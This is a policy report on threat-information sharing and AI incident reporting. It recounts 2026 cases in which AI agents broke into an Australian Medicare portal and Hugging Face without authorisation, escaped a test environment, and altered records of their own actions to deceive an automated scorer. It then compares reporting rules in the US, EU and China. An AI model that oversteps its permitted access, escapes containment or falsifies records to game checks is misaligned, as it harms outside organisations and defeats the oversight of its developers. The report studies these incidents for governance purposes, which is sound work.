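Information sharing did not collapse after the first lapse, although a former Defense Department adviser had predicted that it would "almost cease to exist overnight" (Baker McKenzie, *CISA liability protections terminate*, 2025). The expiry did not prohibit sharing, and the protections still applied to information that companies had already sent, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The Department of Homeland Security also kept its sharing platform running.

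The most careful account of the damage is in *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), by Carrie Cordero and Morgan Peirce of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They found that sharing slowed but did not collapse. The security chief of Health-ISAC, through which health companies exchange warnings, noticed that the companies were less willing to give information to the government and that less seemed to be coming back from it. A director at the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said companies were consulting lawyers more often before sharing.

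The lapse probably does not explain all of this. It began and ended on the same days as a government shutdown, in the same year as CISA's staff cuts. A federal agency with fewer people at work would have sent out fewer warnings even without the lapse. The reports of extra legal review are better evidence of the lapse's effect, because a shutdown gives a company no reason to consult its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit.

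The only large figure comes from a 2025 CyberScoop opinion article, *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*, by Michael Centrella, who works for the security company SecurityScorecard. He wrote that the volume of threat indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%, and that some alerts were arriving one or two days late. He attributed the 70% figure to "preliminary data" from industry groups and federal partners, but did not name them or explain how they had counted.

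Daniel, by contrast, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing over the year, though he thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. He also said that CISA was sending fewer alerts, but blamed that on cuts to its staff and budget. The companies in his association had already committed to exchanging intelligence, so they were among the least likely to stop.

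### The decline of automated sharing while the law was in force

Sharing had already fallen much further while the protections were fully in force. In 2016 CISA set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes technical signs of attacks (indicators) directly between computers. Its users include companies, American agencies and foreign governments, so it also carries warnings across borders. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the number of indicators and defensive measures that participants shared each year.

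| Year | Items shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The law protected companies in the same way from 2020 to 2024, but the volume of items shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency that had contributed about nine million items stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 depended just as much on a single participant, a private security platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants.

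The number of participants fell more steadily, so that decline is harder to attribute to one departure. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. Those he interviewed found the service useful, but only ten of the 135 he approached gave feedback, and none was a federal agency.

Opponents of renewal regard these figures as proof that the law has failed. The Internet Governance Project's *Don't Renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026) calls the service a "ghost town". The IT-ISAC, through which technology companies share threat intelligence, defends the law in *A Decade of CISA 2015* (2025). It points out that thousands of companies receive the same indicators through associations and security vendors, each of which counts as a single participant. Companies also have more ways to share than they did in 2015, and their security teams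 now want information about the attackers most likely to target them rather than as many indicators as possible.

The IT-ISAC is right that the table does not measure sharing in the whole country. In one of its examples, a member discovered that attackers were exploiting an unknown flaw and warned the other members, who could protect themselves two weeks before the manufacturer released a fix. That warning may have been worth more than a million automated indicators, but it would not appear in the inspector general's count. It is also difficult to credit the law with the growth of private channels, since the IT-ISAC was sharing threat intelligence before 2015.

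### When legal permission makes a difference

The European and American lapses created different risks. EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, so a company that scans them without an exception may be breaking the law with each scan. American companies could lawfully share most threat data before 2015 and could still do so during the lapses, but they lost a defence that they would need only if someone sued or investigated them. Losing that defence is a reason to consult a lawyer but seldom a reason to stop sharing altogether, especially when Congress is likely to restore the protection within weeks.

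The second European lapse left much the same gap in the law as the one in 2020, so the size of the legal risk does not explain why it had so little visible effect. Meta made a different decision the second time. It may have expected another renewal, or been somewhat reassured by the companies that had kept scanning during the first lapse. A loss of permission reduces sharing only if it leads an organization that holds a lot of information to share less.

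In both Europe and the United States, very few participants supplied most of the shared information. Facebook probably accounted for most of the fall in Europe, and one agency's departure removed three-quarters of the indicators in the American service. Renewing the American law would not have kept that agency, because the law protects companies from lawsuits and the agency did not need that protection. Legal permission removes one reason to withhold information, but it gives nobody a reason to share and cannot replace a large contributor that leaves for other reasons.

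Repeated short extensions may discourage companies from joining, because the legal protection might be gone in three months. None of these counts would show that harm, because they drop when a participating company stops sharing but not when a new one decides against joining.

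## The OpenAI breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government server that ran a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI knew of the breach by mid-August but did not tell the agency responsible for the server until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The delay was apparently not due to a lack of legal permission to share the information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the breach the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the government's computer systems, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

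The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models on research questions about many subjects, and this one concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent was supposed to answer from published statistics. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then, without being told to, broke into the Medicare portal run by the agency Services Australia.

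### From the breach to the public announcement

On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, arranges them as a timeline. The table below adds to it the date of the report to Australia's cyber agency, from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York, and the date of the technical briefing, from ABC News. Times are Australian. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which was the date in California when it happened.

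| Date | Event | Time since previous event | Who caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent enters the portal | – | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach internally | 54 days | OpenAI and Services Australia, which had not noticed it |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff see the email | 35½ hours | Services Australia, and OpenAI's choice of address |
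| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the cyber agency | 4 days | Services Australia |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 4 days | Australian officials |
| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials on the technical details | 3 days | Australian officials |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 2 days | The government |

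The process took 97 days, and neither side knew about the breach for the first 54. OpenAI found it only because its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, an American AI company. That second breach led OpenAI to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Services Australia had not detected the intruder on its server, and the government has asked why its security agencies missed it.

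The next 29 days are the hardest to defend, because OpenAI knew of a way into a government server and had not told the server's owner. Anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it in the meantime. The company says it meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relies largely on the Guardian's reporting. The post also reports that Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew of it then.

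Australian officials were responsible for most of the last 14 days of delay. The email arrived early on a Thursday morning, which was Wednesday morning in San Francisco. Services Australia checked the inbox in a "daily sweep", but staff didn't see the email until Friday afternoon. A check every 24 hours would have found it by early Friday. The agency's security operations centre is staffed day and night, but evidently nobody there was watching the inbox.

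Staff seem to have treated the email as a routine report of a flaw. OpenAI had described it as a "security vulnerability" and sent it to the address for such reports. On Monday 14 September the agency's head of information security told other executives about "a potential vulnerability", while his team checked that it was real and began to fix it. But OpenAI had also explained in the email that the agent had read internal files and created one of its own. When a report describes a break-in, the recipient has to find out what the intruder took as well as repair the system.

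In the email, OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia first asked the company for details 12 days later, on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny. Gallagher said that until the briefing that day, the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done.

At his press conference, Albanese blamed OpenAI for the delay and for the way it had given notice. When a journalist asked how long the government had taken to get the email out of the public mailbox, he did not say how long it had sat unread. He instead spoke about 15 September, when Services Australia reported it to the cyber agency. The tabled messages show that government staff were also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

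### What the agent accessed

OpenAI and the government agree that there is no evidence the agent reached anyone's medical records. The agent obtained aggregate statistics on subjects such as medical spending. Marles said the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. The two accounts differ on other points, and OpenAI's account changed.

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys. Its public statement of 28 September listed credentials and internal files among the things the agent had retrieved. The mistake could have mattered because someone with a stolen password can come back after the owner has repaired the original flaw. It also weakens OpenAI's reason for waiting, since the company had spent at least 29 days preparing a fuller account and its first report was still wrong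 about something the recipient needed to know.

Marles told reporters on 24 September that the system "has not been in any way compromised" (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later statement that the agent had run commands and written files on the service. Albanese was more careful the same day, saying that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network and that investigators were looking into files the agent had written to an internal server.

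The two sides also described the agent's purpose differently. Albanese assumed the research into spending on medicines had commercial reasons, whereas OpenAI described a training exercise whose results it did not need.

When Albanese spoke, investigators were still trying to find out which other government systems the agents had reached. Four days later, OpenAI named three more organisations, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's models had obtained configuration data and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. They had also taken survey statistics and configuration data from the Victorian health department, and OpenAI said it was unclear whether outsiders should have been able to see these. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the models had failed to get past the access controls and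 downloaded only what appeared to be public material. OpenAI said no individual's records were involved at any of the three.

The direct damage was therefore small. Gallagher said the government had closed the Medicare portal and moved its data to more secure systems, which inconvenienced the researchers who used it.

### Whether OpenAI had to tell Australia

OpenAI does not appear to have had a legal duty to report the breach to Australia. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out of a test. California requires reports of critical safety incidents, but the paper judged that no such breakout had clearly met the state's narrow definition. Even if this one had, the report would have gone to California officials, not to Australia. The EU's AI Act likewise has developers report serious incidents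 to the EU's own AI Office.

Australia has no dedicated AI safety law. Its Privacy Act requires organisations to report certain breaches of personal information they hold, but there is no evidence that the agent obtained any personal information, and the data belonged to the government.

Criminal law sets no deadline for a warning either. Albanese said his government would take urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. Fischer and Presta note that the main American law against hacking requires proof that the accused intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Australian prosecutors could face a similar difficulty, as Chilean police would after an agent stopped a pump that nobody meant it to touch. An investigation might compel OpenAI to produce evidence, but only after somebody had noticed the breach.

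Companies therefore have a lot of freedom to decide whom to tell. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI has said that it should have shared its preliminary findings on the Australian breach sooner, and has not defended its silence there by arguing that no law required it to speak.

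### Finding the right recipient abroad

Several Australian bodies were better placed to handle the warning than whoever checked the public inbox. One was the national cyber security centre run by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Services Australia told the centre about the breach on 15 September. The AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear until 19 September. Albanese said the news went from the mailbox to the cyber agency, then to Gallagher, and then to him and his office. He did not mention any warning from the US government, which could have contacted its Australian counterparts in minutes.

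OpenAI had some reason to email the inbox, which Services Australia had set up so that outsiders could report security problems. A researcher who finds a flaw in a stranger's website normally writes to the address the owner provides. But OpenAI also had direct contact with the Australian government, since its chief executive was meeting the deputy prime minister that month. According to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, a spokesperson said the company had "notified the organizations" and was giving them technical information. That was true of Services Australia, although nobody there saw the email on the day it arrived.

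Finding the right office would have been harder in a country OpenAI knew less well. Suppose an agent is asked to compare fish catches and gets into servers at a ministry in Peru, a port authority in Ghana and a research institute in Norway. An engineer in San Francisco would have to find the responsible office in each country, and might have to write in Spanish. She would also have to convince each recipient that she works for the company, because an unexpected email saying an AI has broken into your server looks like fraud. In the Medicare case, Services Australia spent two working days confirming that the flaw was real.

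Even within Australia, the four organisations belonged to different levels of government, two federal and two state. OpenAI could have phoned the national cyber agency, which could have located all four and vouched for the caller. Computer emergency response teams already keep directories of such contacts for one another. It would have been safest to tell the agency and the systems' owners at the same time, so that if one missed the warning, the other would still receive it.

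A good contact would have saved at most the 12 days between the email and the briefing, because 83 days had already passed when OpenAI first wrote to anyone.

### The apology and Australia's response

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". The company added network restrictions and monitoring to its research systems, including controls to block live internet access. It also set up its own taskforce in Australia on cyber risks from AI.

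Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to apologise again to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Kwon promised the company would notify those affected by a breach immediately and keep them informed. He said the company now understood it should warn people early, "even with partial information". OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, so more organisations may receive late warnings.

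A company that reports at once, with partial information, will sometimes raise a false alarm or get details wrong. But OpenAI waited and got a detail wrong anyway. If it had sent a two-sentence warning in August, Services Australia could have fixed the vulnerability while the investigation continued.

Kwon said OpenAI would support tighter rules in Australia and elsewhere, such as mandatory reporting. Until such rules exist, his promise is voluntary, and it applies only once the company discovers a breach. The same limits apply to an assurance from Dave Orr, the head of safeguards at the rival company Anthropic. He told the inquiry that day that Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner".

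Albanese had already set up a taskforce, led by his own department, that includes the cyber agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. It was to rapidly review whether existing processes could cope with cyber incidents involving AI, whether OpenAI had broken the law, and whether the law needed to change. The review also covers the government's handling of the warning, but the organisations under review are the ones conducting it.

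The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The breach strengthened the case for the legislation but did not prompt it. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* after an August meeting of federal and state leaders, weeks before OpenAI's email, Albanese said parliament would pass national AI laws early the following year. Public opinion already favoured caution. Pearlman cites an August survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

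A new law could require developers to report a breach within a set time of discovering it. A three-day limit, for example, would have removed almost all of OpenAI's 29-day delay, but not the 54 days before it. Australia would have to enforce the limit against a company whose engineers and records are in California. It has some leverage, because American AI companies want to build data centres and research laboratories in Australia. A smaller country with less to offer might pass the same law and receive no reports.

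### Twenty visa applications to the State Department

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a malfunction that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 and that affected its own government. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

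Anthropic itself reported the matter to the US government. The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Within days it had put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to them. Australia could summon and question OpenAI's executives, but it had no comparable authority over how the company ran its tests in the United States.

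Two cases at two companies are too few to show that AI companies tell their own government promptly and leave foreigners waiting. An unwanted visa form is also easier to admit to than a break-in, and Anthropic went public after seeing how Australia had reacted to OpenAI's delay. The public disclosure was not especially quick either, since Americans learned of the first applications at least four months after the model filed them, compared with 97 days for the breach in Australia.

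Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows that victims in a company's own country can also wait a long time to be told. In July one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, who complained of a delay of roughly two months. As in Australia, most of that time passed before the company knew what its model had done. National borders did not cause the delay, so a better list of foreign contacts would not have shortened it.

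The Australian case differs in what OpenAI did after it learned of the breach. It might have taken just as long to inform an American agency, since it was waiting to finish its investigation. But an American agency would now be backed by a White House demand for immediate disclosure, and US federal officials are building a channel to receive such reports. Those reports will go to Washington, so if the next server breached is in Canberra, Australian officials will still depend on a warning from the company or from an American official who decides to pass it on.

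## The Hugging Face breach under three sets of reporting rules

Hugging Face, whose breach led OpenAI to discover the Medicare intrusion, is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the breach the day after it found the evidence, although no rule clearly required this. California officials said the breach fell below their reporting threshold, lawyers disagree about whether EU law required a report, and the White House had not yet started designing a process for receiving such reports.

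### The breach and the investigations

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems so hard that its makers thought some might be impossible. The agents ran on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. They were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping from it in late May and let the evaluation continue.

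Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the later dates. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to check its own systems. It found on 20 July that the agents were its own and said so publicly on 21 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

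Three reports followed. Hugging Face published its report on 29 July, with technical evidence from its systems. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a joint 91-page report. OpenAI had asked the two organisations for their review and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned, but limited the review to the week from 7 to 13 July.

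About 700 agents took part. The outside review by METR and Redwood found that they could already produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that it would accept those answers, contrary to The Decoder's report that they wanted to steal the solutions. The public still does not know exactly what instructions OpenAI gave the agents. The review covered one week in July, so it could not examine the decision in May to keep the test running.

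### California's threshold

SB 53's 15-day reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and its 24-hour reports of imminent danger go to a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
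- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) becomes real and does harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. The breach clearly falls outside the first three kinds, because nobody was hurt and no published account puts the damage near a billion dollars.

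The fourth comes closer to applying. The agents altered records of their own actions to convince the scorer that they had solved the problems honestly, and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the law provides no way to measure that risk. One official could conclude that 700 agents cooperating in a break-in showed such a risk, while another could conclude that they were only cheating on a test. The developer's lawyers have to decide first, and they have a strong incentive to choose the second view.

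Before the end of July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the breach showed a need for better requirements to share information. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, will not meet that need in a case like this one. Both laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta found that they use essentially the same definition as California.

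The New York law also sets up an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the agency will miss many incidents because the law covers only models that took a lot of money and computing power to train. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might never see it, because the model would be running on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang therefore want everyone who supplies or runs AI systems to report incidents, not only the original developers.

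### The European definition and the first enforcement test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones. These developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

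A break-in at a technology company is not obviously any of these. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, nevertheless gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance also counts such breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. They think the legal definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

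It is also unclear which models the duty covers, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach chiefly on a model it never released. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and did go on sale, which weakens the argument for an exemption. SB 53 does cover a developer's internal use of its models, but the incident must involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk. An escape from a test can therefore fall outside both laws if it hurts nobody. OpenAI said the agents lacked the safeguards it puts on public products, so the models that the European exemption might cover are also the ones most likely to escape.

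OpenAI's decisions about what to report have been hard to predict. It notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. It also filed a formal serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their messages, although this did no measurable harm. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software components. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI reported the wiki incident because it had just said it needed to disclose more, and a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. If so, a regulator in Brussels may learn more about a company's incidents when the company's reputation is in trouble.

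When the breach happened, the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer questions. Article 55 had applied since August 2025, but the Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most powerful models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

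In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. It was also investigating Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A company can be fined for giving incomplete or misleading answers to such a request (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

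Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. These topics bear on whether a company can contain its agents, but the requests will not settle how soon it must report an escape. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing entirely outside the Act. If they are right, the AI Office will depend on what companies choose to tell it about unreleased models.

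### US federal practice

As in the Medicare case, no US federal law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. The White House task force did not demand immediate disclosure until October. It then chose Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design the reporting process.

A day later, the technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. According to Hoefer, the agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. An event can count even if nobody outside the company is harmed, but not if its primary cause was an attacker's instructions, such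 as commands hidden in a web page that the agent reads.

The Hugging Face breach easily fits this definition, and the May escapes, which harmed nobody outside OpenAI, probably would too. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. They ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. Of the three sets of rules, this one has the definitions best suited to such a malfunction, but companies are free to ignore them. The task force's demand is a statement of policy and cannot create a legal duty.

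### The deadlines applied to one breach

The table applies each rule to what OpenAI knew on 20 July 2026, as if the rule had been in force and had covered the breach.

| Rule | Did the breach qualify? | Time limit | OpenAI's last day to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US task force and voluntary practices, October 2026 | Yes | Immediately, according to the task force | 20 July |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, from 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours | 23 July |
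| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| SB 53 | No, according to California officials | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4 August |
| China's rules on generative AI | Probably not | "Promptly" | No fixed date |

OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before every fixed deadline, so a shorter deadline would not have given Hugging Face an earlier warning. As in Australia, most of the delay came before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. A rule requiring developers to report those signals might have helped, but the state and European rules all require reports only after something worse has happened.

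China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a company that finds illegal content or misuse of its model to stop it, correct the problem and promptly inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). China's 2023 rules on deepfakes also require a timely report. These rules don't cover an agent that escapes from a test without anyone's help, because that is neither illegal content nor misuse.

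The victim's reporting duties in China could still apply. *AI incident reporting*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a draft measure on cybersecurity incidents that would also have covered serious ones involving advanced AI. The final version took effect in November 2025. Most network operators have four hours to report a sufficiently serious incident, and some have only one. If an agent broke into a Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face and did enough damage, the authorities could hear about it from the victim long before the agent's developer knew.

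### Whether officials can pass a report abroad

Suppose OpenAI's agents had instead broken into a software platform in Nairobi, whose staff had noticed nothing. OpenAI finds the breach and reports it to the authorities in California, Brussels and Washington. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires OpenAI to warn the platform, so its staff may have to rely on one of those authorities to tell them.

| Who receives the report | How confidential it is | Whether they may send it to Kenya |
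|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from the state's public records law | Not expressly; the law lists only American recipients |
| State authorities in New York and Illinois | Nobody will file a report before 2027 | Untested |
| EU AI Office | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Yes, if the EU and Kenya have a suitable confidentiality arrangement |
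| NIST, the NSA and CISA | Depends on general laws on public records and trade secrets | Generally yes, within those laws |
| Chinese authorities | The government decides | The government decides |

SB 53 does not forbid California from sharing a report with Kenya. But officials must weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security before sending a report even to a recipient on the law's list. An official who has to weigh these risks before sharing a report with a federal agency is unlikely to try sending one to an unlisted government in Africa. The safest course is to send the report to the federal agency and hope that it informs Kenya.

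The EU has the clearest legal route. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an arrangement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without such an arrangement with Kenya, the AI Office could still send a warning that left out the confidential parts. The platform could then start looking for an intruder, although its engineers might need the omitted details to find everything the agents had touched.

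CISA could act fastest. US law makes cooperation with international partners on cyber threats part of its job, and it could call Kenya's national response team the same afternoon. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act might also protect OpenAI when it gives CISA the technical signs of the attack, as long as Congress keeps renewing the law.

A Chinese developer would have less freedom to help Kenya directly, because China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. The government can approve the transfer or send a warning itself, but its rules on generative AI don't oblige it to do either. The Chinese, American and European rules all specify when a developer must inform an official, but mostly leave the official to decide whether to inform anyone abroad.

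### GovAI's recommendations

In a brief, GovAI uses the Hugging Face breach to argue that existing rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them. GovAI makes seven recommendations to US states and the EU.

| Recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report the escapes in May |
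| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Nobody could argue that an unreleased model was exempt |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | The outside review could have gone beyond one week in July |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face might have known whom to call by 16 July |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Investigators would not depend on what OpenAI happened to have saved |
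| Try out safe harbours for early and candid reports | Staff might have raised early signals with less fear of a lawsuit |
| Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers would have a right to the findings, and someone would inspect OpenAI's new controls |

Requiring reports of near misses would be the most valuable addition for foreign victims. The May escapes came about three weeks before the Medicare intrusion and six weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face. After a report, a regulator could have asked why OpenAI was still running the test, and other developers could have checked their own test environments for the same weakness. The report alone would not have stopped the test.

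For several days in July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but OpenAI did not know that the agent was its own. Better attribution would have prevented that delay. But agents that tamper with their own records might also remove an identifying mark, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model can leave the mark out from the start.

### Over-reporting and cost

Requiring developers to report near misses could give officials more reports than they can read. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that communicated with each other on an improvised message board. A badly written rule could require a separate report for each agent, and a regulator might miss the one about Hugging Face. The federal definitions reduce this risk because they count only significant actions and reasonably foreseeable or imminent risks. A rule could also let a developer group related events in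 one report. The May escapes would still qualify under either limit.

Developers who follow the European code should already have much of the information. Hennis points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses, but the code mentions them three times. Signatories must, for example, consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety plans if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. Reporting would therefore add the work of writing up and sending this information.

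Near misses also don't have to be reported to the same place as serious incidents. Wei and Heim found that the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. In one study of collisions between wildlife and aircraft, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already filed. An AI incident reporting system with several channels could likewise combine a developer's account with that of the company its agent attacked. The Hugging Face breach supports having several channels, because the victim noticed it first.

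Independent investigations are expensive. METR and Redwood needed 91 pages to cover a single week at one company, and few organisations have the skills to do such work. GovAI would reserve investigations for sufficiently serious events, which would limit the cost but add another threshold open to legal dispute. The cost would also fall more heavily on small developers, unless a public body paid.

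Paying more would not guarantee a reliable answer. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. Transcripts of the agents' reasoning are useful evidence, but investigators need to compare them with records the agents could not alter, such as Hugging Face's logs. Matias and Zhang also want strong standards for disclosing and limiting conflicts of interest. METR and Redwood were open about the limits of their review, but OpenAI chose the investigators and the dates.

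### Self-incrimination and safe harbours

Hoefer notes that a candid report could help prosecutors as well as plaintiffs. OpenAI's admission that it saw models escaping in May could help someone argue in court that the company should have foreseen the July attack. Under American law, a company can't refuse to produce documents on the grounds that they incriminate it, but its employees have a right not to incriminate themselves. An engineer may therefore be more reluctant than her employer to write down what she noticed in May.

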